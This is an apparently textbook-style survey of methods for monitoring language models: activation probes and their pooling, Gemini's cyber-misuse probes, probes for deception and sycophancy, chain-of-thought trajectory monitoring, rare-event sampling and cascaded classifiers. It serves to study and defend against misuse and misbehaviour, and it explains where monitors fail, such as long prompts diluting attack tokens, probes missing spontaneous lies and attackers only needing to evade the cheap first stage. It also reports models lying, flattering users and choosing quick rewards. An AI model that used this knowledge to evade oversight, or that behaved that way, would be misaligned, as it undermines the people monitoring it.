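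The last step is to choose a threshold, preferably on data not used in training. Even then, the false positive rate may change on new data. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) set the threshold of a probe for harmful responses so that it flagged 5% of the safe responses in a calibration set. On the test set, it flagged 19% of the safe responses.

### One score for a whole text

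A probe of this kind scores each token separately. For example, ten tokens of a prompt might describe an attack and have a weighted sum of 4 each, while all the other tokens have −2. The overseer usually wants one score for the whole text, and combining the token scores into one is called pooling.

Averaging the token scores works on a short prompt, but at 1,000 tokens the mean is −1.94, almost the same as for a prompt without an attack. The maximum score is 4 at any length, but a longer text gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. If one harmless token in 100,000 reaches 4, about 1% of 1,000-token prompts and nearly every million-token prompt will set off a false alarm.

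A rolling mean averages the scores in a sliding window and keeps the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, the attack scores 4 and a single stray token scores only −1.4. But it can miss an attack whose parts are far apart and look harmless on their own.

A probe can also read only the last token's activations. The model's attention blocks can carry information there from earlier tokens, but they learn to carry what helps predict the next words. The last token's activations may therefore contain little about a request made early in a long text.

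An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two trained vectors, q for a token's importance and v for its content:

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ)

If q · x is higher by 5 for the attack tokens, each of them gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. In the prompt of 1,000 tokens, the ten attack tokens then get 60% of the total weight, and the score is 1.6. In a prompt of a million tokens they get 0.15%, and the score falls back to −1.99. Learned attention therefore works on longer prompts than the mean does, but a long enough prompt still dilutes the attack tokens.

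*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six pooling methods for probes meant to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The attention probe, the mean and a mean weighted by the token scores performed best, with similar results. Using only the last token consistently did poorly. Taking the maximum came close to the best methods only on medical data, where a few specific words may indicate high stakes.

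The ranking also depends on when the overseer needs the answer. Guan and colleagues tested four methods on responses that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote itself, first on the complete response and then while the response was still growing:

| Pooling | AUROC, complete response | Harmful responses caught during writing | Safe responses with a false alarm during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% |
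| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Rolling mean | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% |

The four perform almost equally on complete responses. While the model is still writing, the last token does much worse than the others, because the monitor judges each reading on its own and a single erratic one sets off the alarm. The rolling mean also raises the alarm earliest, typically 14% of the way through a harmful response.

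### The probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt. The task is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" counts as an attack, but a request to explain how a known breach worked doesn't.

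Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a request among several code repositories. Training a probe on such long prompts is possible but costs 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the stored activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues therefore wanted a probe that they could train on short prompts and that would still work on long ones. None of the 3,175 prompts in their training set were long, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

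All their new designs first pass each activation through a small neural network with two layers of width 100. In the MultiMax design, several heads (each with its own vector v) then pick their highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the small network's output for token j. Because the score involves no averaging, a long prompt can't dilute it. Another design, the rolling attention probe, computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

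The table shows error rates on the test sets. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since real attacks are rare.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless chats flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
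| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% | 2.53% |
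| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

The earlier designs fail on long prompts, as expected from the arithmetic. The mean and the attention probe miss nearly all the attacks, and the methods based on a maximum raise too many false alarms. The rolling attention probe avoids both problems and does nearly as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts.

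It helps less with other kinds of shift. The rolling attention probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many of the rewritten attacks. The false-alarm rates on multi-turn chats are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of only 61 conversations. If so, the difference between 11.5% and 6.6% is three conversations.

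Kramár and colleagues tested a variant of the rolling attention probe that had an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results don't support their claim that the probe outperforms all the language models they tested. The uncertainty is large enough that the methods may be about equally good, and the probe costs a tiny fraction as much to run.

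They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. This lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average compared with a typical start, less than the 3.9 points gained by going from the linear mean to the best design.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score well, did part of the design work. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. It rediscovered MultiMax early on, and its final design combines the highest and lowest values in the text. By the measure used during the search, this design closed about half the gap between the original probe and a perfect one. The gain was smaller in the final comparison, from 3.53% to 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, since some random starts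 score well by luck.

The probes AlphaEvolve designed were trained only on short prompts, but the scores that guided its search included results on long prompts. Their success on long prompts is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than the rolling attention probe's success.

Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the deployment. The error rates they report come from test sets, so they don't measure how well the deployed probes work on live traffic.

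### What the labels teach the probe

Security experts labelled the short attack prompts for the Gemini probes. Other researchers avoid this work by having a language model write and label the examples. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and then write user messages for each. They discarded ambiguous cases and messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor".

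Some giveaway words still affected the finished probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but rated it low-stakes when the word "emergency" was removed. It could also wrongly rate text advocating "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues also note that a probe trained on GPT-4o's labels may learn GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with those labels.

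The choice of negative examples matters as much. Bajwa and Poesio wanted a probe to detect sycophancy, but a sycophantic reply looks just like honest agreement with a user who is right. They used such agreement for 29% of their negative examples, so a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify those examples.

Labels for deception are harder to get, because models rarely lie in response to everyday prompts that don't ask them to. Researchers often instruct the model to lie, as in the Pluto example. But attention carries information from the system prompt into the activations of the reply, so a probe trained this way may learn to detect the instruction to lie. Such a probe would not detect a lie the model told unprompted.

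Two experiments suggest that this is a real problem. The lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper cautions that the missed lies were subtle, so they may be harder to detect.

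*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of deception could detect the other. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfectly accurate on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception. The directions for the two kinds overlapped only partly. Their cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.01 for unrelated ones.

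This favours on-policy labels, which record what the model did without being instructed to. Collecting them takes a lot of work when the behaviour is rare, since someone has to sample and judge many responses to find a few positive examples. They may also matter more for some behaviours than for others. According to Papernotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, probes for behaviours visible in the text still work well when trained on data from other sources, but probes for deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance are much less reliable.

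### Following the score through the reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, an overseer can read thousands of activations before the answer appears. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) scores every token of the prompt and the chain of thought with a probe. It uses the shape of the resulting curve, the probe trajectory, to predict whether the final response will be harmful.

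A probe that reads one token at a time is useless for this, because its score jumps by 0.26 on average from each token to the next. Chrabąszcz and colleagues steady it with a running maximum. A small network φ transforms each activation h, and the probe keeps the highest value so far in every entry of the result:

uₜ = max over i ≤ t of φ(hᵢ)
pₜ = σ(w · uₜ + b)

The entries of u can only grow, but some weights in w are negative, so the score p can still fall. The full probe combines these scores from 12 to 14 layers and has 46 to 86 million parameters, far more than a linear probe.

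On seven reasoning models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the probe's maximum value over tokens at the end of the chain of thought already predicted harmful responses with an average AUROC of 0.925. Averaging over tokens instead gave 0.913, and using only the last token gave 0.720.

The score's trajectory shows how it reached its final value. A probe that uses only the final value cannot distinguish a run that fell from 0.9 to 0.4 from one that climbed from 0.1 to 0.4. Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarise each trajectory by features such as its average, slope, volatility and the ratio of its last value to its peak, and train a second classifier on them. For harmfulness, the most useful features describe the level at which the trajectory settles.

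The final value had an AUROC below 0.70 in 34 of the 112 tested combinations of model, training data and test data. In those 34, the trajectory classifier raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average. It added little or nothing where the final value already worked well, as on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries.

Part of this gain probably comes from correcting the sign of the final value rather than from the shape of the curve. On the safety dataset Aegis, the final value for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307, and the trajectory classifier reached 0.802. Reversing the sign of the final value would have given 0.693.

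The two methods also learned from different labels. The probe used existing datasets' labels for conversations placed in a fixed template, while the trajectory classifier trained on what the model went on to do. For Gemma-4-12B on the dataset WildGuardTest, adding the trajectory raised the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.976, but a probe trained on the model's own behaviour reached 0.963 without the trajectory. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that templates are nearly as good as the model's own responses for training. This holds for the five Llama and Qwen models, but both Gemma models lost at least 0.10 with the running maximum.

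The cases that matter most to an overseer are those where the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the final value and the trajectory each caught about 40% of these cases. The trajectory did better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for the difference to be significant.

Predicting wrong answers in mathematics was harder. The final value had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH (competition problems) and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K (school problems). When Chrabąszcz and colleagues left out one type of MATH problem at a time and tested on it, the trajectory added 0.063 to the AUROC on average. In transfer between the two datasets, it gave the five Llama and Qwen models no gain.

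The curves also differ in how early accuracy levels off. In mathematics, the first 5% of the reasoning was enough for nearly full accuracy, while predictions of harm improved steadily as the reasoning went on. But an overseer watching a live run doesn't know when 5% has passed, and the order reverses when the reasoning is measured in tokens. Predictions of harm levelled off after about 1,000 tokens, while those for mathematics were still improving at 4,000.

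### What a probe can read that the output cannot

A probe can read information in the model's activations even if the model is not about to express it. After the payroll message, the output distribution covers only the next token, which might be "I" whether or not the activations encode that the message looks like a test. An overseer can append a question or a sentence, but then learns only what the model would say in reply.

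A little geometry shows how an answer can miss what the model has computed. The logit difference between Yes and No can be written as

d = u · h

where h is the final activation after rescaling and u is the difference between the two tokens' columns in the unembedding matrix. Suppose h has two entries and u is (1, 0). The activations (3, −1) and (3, 1) then both give d = 3, so the model answers Yes to both. If the second entry records whether a conclusion is valid, the Yes–No readout can't recover it, but a probe with weights (0, 1) can.

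The loss comes from looking at only two tokens. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the activation has entries, so an analyst with all the logits could normally reconstruct the final activation. A probe has a more fundamental advantage at earlier layers, which may hold information that is missing from the last layer and so cannot be recovered even from all the logits.

Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to tell apart three reasons why a model's answers may reveal nothing:

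- **Miscalibration:** d ranks the cases well, but nearly all its values lie on the same side of zero.
- **Concealment:** a probe ranks the cases well, but d does not.
- **Absence:** neither does.

The main example of apparent hidden knowledge turned out to be mostly miscalibration. Qwen3-0.6B answered Yes to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, although half the conclusions were false. A probe had an AUROC of 0.964, but d alone reached 0.887 without any training, and moving the threshold away from zero raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over d shrank to 0.008.

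*Inside-Out* (2025) found a much larger difference on factual questions. In three models, a score computed from the internal states captured on average 40% more knowledge than any score based on the output. Villuri and colleagues argue that open-ended answers make such comparisons hard to interpret. When they let models answer freely, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer text matched or beat the probes. It is unclear how much of the 40% difference such features could explain.

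They also built a task that rules out such visible clues. The model reads a list of moves on a grid and judges whether a stated end position is correct. The wrong positions are the correct answers to other lists. On short paths the probe reached 0.70 and d only 0.59, so the activations held information that the Yes–No readout largely missed. On long paths the probe reached 0.58 and d 0.54, which suggests that the model had not computed the answer.

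## Sampled runs, and what each signal costs

To measure a behaviour by sampling, the overseer runs the model n times on the same prompt, has a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) mark each rollout, and reports the share that shows the behaviour. The judge sees what the model did after its full reasoning, whatever the wording, so the overseer does not have to guess the phrasing in advance. Sampling also requires no labelled activations.

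### How many runs a rate needs

If the true behaviour probability is p, the estimate is typically off by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The earlier estimate of 3%, from 100 replies to the payroll message, has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many runs.

Rare behaviours take many rollouts to measure. At p = 0.001, an overseer needs 1,000 rollouts to see the behaviour once on average, and 37% of such sets won't contain it at all. A set with no cases only puts an upper limit on p. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of p takes about 100,000 rollouts. Much rarer failures can still matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times if a billion users run agents continuously.

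Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small sample can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but less safe beyond 1,000 samples per request.

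These figures depend on the judge, which has its own error rates:

expected share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose p is 0.001 and the judge catches every harmful rollout but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The expected share flagged is then 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and sampling more rollouts does not correct the error. False alarms matter especially when counting requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as harmful even if every answer were safe. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests that this judge does better, because even if every flag were wrong, 17.9% would correspond to about one false alarm in 50,000 answers. If the judge is equally reliable on the other models, false alarms can explain only a small part of the 74.0%.

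A judge's scores can also be too coarse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that used only about ten values on its scale, so the share of answers below a threshold mostly reflected how often it gave one number. The judged rates did not separate a model trained on insecure code from one trained on similar code with an educational purpose. The paper therefore relied mainly on an output readout, which compares the log-probabilities of prepared misaligned and aligned answers.

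### Fewer runs for rare behaviours

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by sampling from an altered model q that misbehaves more often. The overseer then corrects for the alteration by weighting each response by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ) / P_q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the only harmful response has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. If the 500 samples came from the original model, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

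Angell and colleagues made the altered model by adding a direction that weakens refusal to the activations. They could also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps the weights from varying too much. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but took 10 to 20 times fewer runs. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri combined the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant and report needing 30 times fewer runs.

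The method's estimate will usually be too low if the altered model misbehaves in different ways from the original, because the samples will then rarely include the failures the original is most prone to. The overseer also needs the token probabilities of both models, and adding a direction to the activations requires access to the model's internals.

Even a precise estimate applies only to the prompt tested. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

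### Sampled runs as training labels

Sampled rates also serve as the ground truth for testing signals that take less compute. Aranguri's prediction task, for instance, used 100 rollouts per prompt to establish which prompts ever led the model to mention a test. An overseer can also train a predictor on sampled rates, and so do the runs once instead of repeating them for every new prompt.

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, used sampled runs to train probes. They studied four open reasoning models and six behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and obeying instructions planted in a document. They drew ten responses to each prompt, cut each response after every sentence, and let the model continue ten times from every cut. They labelled each sentence with the share of its continuations that ended in the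 behaviour. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some of the ten responses but not in others, so a single run often gives the wrong impression of what a model tends to do.

Ten continuations give a rough label. In one example, the model complied with a request in 70% of continuations after opening with "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% after "Alright, so I need to". Kortukov and colleagues cite this as evidence that a minor difference in wording can have a large effect. But the 30-point difference has a standard error of about 21 points, so it could easily be chance.

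A linear probe was trained on the activations at the end of each sentence, using 100 prompts for training and 100 others for testing. It predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not with 64% to 91% accuracy, exceeding 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Its probability estimates were off by 0.2 to 0.3 on average for multiple-choice questions and mostly by 0.1 to 0.2 for free-form responses. Part of that error comes from the labels, since a label based on ten runs is off by 0.12 on average when the true probability is 0.5.

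A probe trained only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour had already happened, was much worse at predicting that behaviour from the reasoning. The gap narrowed towards the end of the chain of thought and disappeared in the answer. So a probe that recognises sycophancy in a finished reply may be of little use for forecasting it, and an overseer who wants a forecast needs to train the probe on labels from later behaviour.

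Kortukov and colleagues also used the predictions to control the model. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, and a small neural network trained on the same labels chose among them. This lowered the rate at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B chose a quick reward over a better long-term outcome from 46.2% to 5.1%. Reversing the network's selection raised the rate to 88.9%. Because these rates come from new responses, they are good evidence that the predictions carry information about what the model will do.

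In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a whole model instead of a probe. Given one complete run, their forecaster predicts how likely another run is to give the same answer. They ran OLMo-3-7B-Think ten times on each of 4,500 prompts. If seven of the ten runs gave the same answer, the label for each of those seven was 6/9, the share of the other runs that agreed with it. The forecaster started as a copy of OLMo with a new output stage, and training adjusted all its weights.

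The table shows how well the forecaster's predictions ranked the runs, compared with two large models that read the same text and with OLMo's average log-probability for the tokens of its final answer. The numbers are rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Dataset | Trained forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
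| FEVEROUS (factual claims) | 0.580 | 0.607 | 0.537 | 0.495 |
| RuleTaker (logic puzzles) | 0.627 | 0.069 | 0.245 | 0.057 |
| TreeCut (word problems) | 0.140 | −0.043 | 0.058 | 0.098 |
| All three together | 0.571 | 0.308 | 0.305 | 0.129 |

The forecaster's large overall lead comes mostly from the logic puzzles. On factual claims, Claude did slightly better than the forecaster, and the log-probability of the answer, which needs no training, came fairly close. None of the methods did well on word problems.

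The forecaster's lead was smaller on a second task, predicting how much removing one part of the prompt would change the answer. It scored 0.731, compared with 0.690 for Claude and 0.672 for GPT-5.4.

In another version, Levy and colleagues froze OLMo's weights and trained only the output stage, which is in effect a large probe. It scored 0.475 on repeated answers, better than both readers, but only 0.245 on the effect of removing part of the prompt. The activations seem to contain the information for both tasks, but most of the information for the second seems to be in a form that the output stage couldn't extract.

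The forecasters need labels from the kind of task they will monitor. When Levy and colleagues trained them on two datasets and tested them on the third, the correlation for repeated answers was 0.242 on FEVEROUS, 0.005 on RuleTaker and 0.118 on TreeCut. Further training on the third dataset, for up to about 600 steps, raised the correlations to 0.539, 0.438 and 0.193.

### Ten properties on one reasoning trace

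The amount of computation each signal takes is easiest to compare with an example. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generates a 2,000-token chain of thought, in 40 sentences of 50 tokens each. The overseer wants to check ten properties, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested and whether it plans to misuse a password. By a common rule of thumb, processing a token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, which is 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token for this model.

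Probes add almost no computation. A linear probe on activations with 8,192 entries takes about 16,000 operations per token. Running ten probes on all 2,000 tokens takes about 3.3 × 10⁸ operations, less than 1% of the operations needed to generate a single token.

Scoring forced sentences requires the model to process extra tokens, but it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text, because the program caches the attention blocks' intermediate results for that text during generation. For a five-token sentence at a boundary, the original run already gives the probability of the first token, and processing the first four tokens gives the probabilities of the rest. The model therefore processes four extra tokens per sentence, or 40 × 10 × 4 = 1,600 in total.

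Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess everything before each boundary, an average of 1,025 tokens. Across 400 separate checks, it would process more than 410,000 tokens.

The overseer can also ask ten yes-or-no questions about the finished text, which takes less compute if the questions come after the text. A token's activations depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so a question placed first changes the activations of the whole text, and ten questions require ten passes over 2,000 tokens. If the questions come last, the model can process the text once and then branch into ten short continuations. At 20 tokens per question, this adds 200 tokens, provided that the monitored model answers the questions itself and its cache is still available. Separate branches also keep the answer to one question from influencing the next.

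Putting the question at the end of the prompt may reduce accuracy somewhat. McKenzie and colleagues mention this saving for their own monitors but say its effect on performance is unclear. They tried four prompt templates on six models and chose the template that ends with the question for only one of them.

Sampling 100 new rollouts of the same length takes 200,000 tokens, and a judge then has to read them. But the judge can look for all ten properties in the same rollouts.

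| Method | Extra tokens for the model | Preparation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten linear probes on every token | 0 | Labelled examples for each property | Activations |
| Ten questions after the text | 200 | Wording of the questions | Token probabilities |
| Ten forced sentences at 40 boundaries | 1,600 | Choice of the sentences | Token probabilities |
| Ten trained forecasters | 20,000 | Repeated runs on many prompts, then training | Weights |
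| 100 rollouts | 200,000 | Instructions for the judge | Text only |

The forecasters use more computation than probes because each is a separately trained copy of the model, so it has to read the trace itself and can't reuse the original activations. Levy and colleagues still estimate that their forecasters use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used by the large models that read the same runs.

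Of the methods in the table, an outside evaluator who has access only to a model's text can use only sampling. An evaluator who can also obtain the probabilities of chosen tokens can get by with far fewer rollouts. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, forced sentences needed 10 to 100 times fewer rollouts than a judge.

Probes need compute mainly for labelling their training data. Labelling 100 prompts as Kortukov and colleagues did would take 100 × 10 × 40 × 10 = 400,000 continuations in this example. At an average of 975 remaining tokens each, that is 390 million tokens, as much as sampling 100 rollouts for each of 1,950 prompts. A developer that handles millions of prompts a day would quickly save more compute than this by using a probe. An evaluator with a benchmark of 500 prompts would use less compute by sampling, and would get more accurate rates. Probes that can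 learn from synthetic examples avoid most of the labelling compute.

Operation counts overstate how much time probes save. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) measured how long it takes to screen prompts for Llama-3.2-3B. Using its most elaborate probe was just over twice as fast as first running a separate guard model with 780 million parameters, and took 1 GB less memory. Most of the remaining time goes to running the main model, which is necessary with any monitor.

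### Monitors that reuse the model's own computation

McKenzie and colleagues compared a probe with separate monitor models at detecting high-stakes conversations. They trained the probe on synthetic messages and tested it on six other datasets, which included medical notes, posts about mental health and conversations with tool use. Its mean AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probe takes about 16,000 operations per token and an 8-billion-parameter monitor takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰, so they report that the probe uses a million times less computation. The comparison assumes that the monitored model is running anyway and leaves out the computation used for training.

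The larger monitors caught more high-stakes conversations when false alarms were kept low. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of them and the best language model caught 55%, so neither is good enough to block users automatically.

A few labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run helped considerably. Adding 32 improved the probe's ranking, and with more it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so it isn't clear whether probes benefit from them more than those models would.

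Anthropic had reason to look for savings because using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cheaper ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They trained all the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and compared them at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a detector with a higher rate is of little use in production.

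One probe scores every token, keeps a moving average in which each new token counts for half, and reports the highest value that average reaches. It performed better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, while adding almost no compute itself. A probe that used the average activation across the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model.

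In another design, the overseer appends a question about whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and a probe reads the activation at the last token. This was about as accurate as the moving average but used more compute, roughly 3% of the main model's, because the model has to process the question.

The best of the low-compute detectors shared every layer with the main model except the last, which was retrained. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the main model, while using an estimated 4%. Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential, so the compute figures for this design and for the moving average are only illustrative.

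All these results come from fixed sets of prompts. The people who wrote the attacks had targeted other Claude models and didn't know about these detectors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do worse against attackers who target them directly.

### Letting a cheap signal choose what a costly one reads

An overseer can combine a cheap monitor with an expensive one by running the cheap one on everything and the expensive one only on what it flags. The average cost per case is

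cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two monitors and f is the share of cases that the cheap one passes on. If a probe costs 0.1% of the main model and passes 5% of prompts to a classifier as large as the main model, the total is 5.1% instead of 100%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that such combinations could cut the cost by more than ten times without a significant loss of accuracy.

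The probe can use a low threshold because a false alarm only uses some extra computation. A miss is more serious because the attack never reaches the more compute-intensive classifier, so an attacker only has to evade the probe. If the probe sends 90% of attacks to the classifier, the system can't catch more than 90%, however good the classifier is.

The combination can also be more accurate than the expensive monitor alone, if the two make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues sent the 40% of conversations on which their probe was least certain to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the two scores. This matched the accuracy of running Llama on every conversation. With their strongest monitor, the combination saved computation but did not raise the best accuracy. Kramár and colleagues report that combining a Gemini probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at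 about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

The rule for choosing which conversations to pass to a more compute-intensive monitor has to suit the base rate. McKenzie and colleagues passed on those with probe scores closest to the median. Half the conversations in their test data were high-stakes, so the median was a sensible guess at the boundary between the two groups. If only one in 10,000 were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the monitor would mostly read cases that were clearly not high-stakes. A fixed threshold near the top of the score range avoids this problem.

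Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), works this way. A linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, and it needed about 40 times less computation than running such a classifier on every exchange. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how the large developers screen their traffic, gives Anthropic's estimate of the overhead as roughly 1% of computation, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first system.

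The evidence that the new system is also harder to break is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average in that many attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

According to *Exstill*, OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to decide what to send to its Safety Reasoner, which takes more computation to run. But OpenAI monitors all of its Astra model's tool use for signs of misalignment, and says this takes significant computation.

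Sampling can also be the compute-heavy stage. In the example with 2,000-token traces, 100 rollouts for every prompt would multiply the compute needed to run the model by about 100. If a probe or a forced sentence picked out the 1% of prompts that most needed checking, and only those got rollouts, the rollouts would add an average of 2,000 tokens per prompt, which would only double the compute.

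## How much a probe adds to the model's own confidence

An overseer who already records token probabilities gains from a probe only if it finds errors that the probabilities miss, so the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it helps. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and checking for low confidence finds 20 of the wrong ones. A probe that finds the same 20 adds nothing. A probe that finds only 8 wrong answers does worse alone, but if all 8 are among the 10 that the confidence check missed, using both raises the total from 20 to 28.

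A probe's scores and the model's output probabilities are likely to carry some of the same information, because the model computes those probabilities from the activations that the probe reads. For example, if the activations lead to middling probabilities for two different dates, a probe for wrong answers may have learned to detect that uncertainty.

### Taking confidence out of the correlation

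The overlap is easy to measure on next-word prediction, because any text shows which token came next. The error on one token is its loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.05 gives about 3.0.

The measurement starts with a linear regression that predicts each token's loss from the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the activation vector. A token gets a positive label if its actual loss is above the prediction and a negative label otherwise. For example, if the regression predicts a loss of 0.4 at a given confidence, a token at that confidence with a loss of 3.0 is positive and one with a loss of 0.1 is negative. A linear probe then learns to predict the labels from the activations at a middle layer.

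The last step is to compute a partial correlation, which measures how closely the probe's score x follows the loss y among tokens with the same value of a control z:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Each r on the right is an ordinary rank correlation between two of the quantities, and z is the model's lack of confidence. If the correlation is 0.5 between the score and the loss, 0.5 between z and the score, and 0.6 between z and the loss, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.3) / √(0.75 × 0.64), or 0.29.

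Those invented numbers are close to the real ones for the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The probe's score has a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss, and controlling for confidence lowers that correlation to 0.289. Across 14 open models, the controls remove between 44% and 76% of the raw correlation, with an average of 60.3%.

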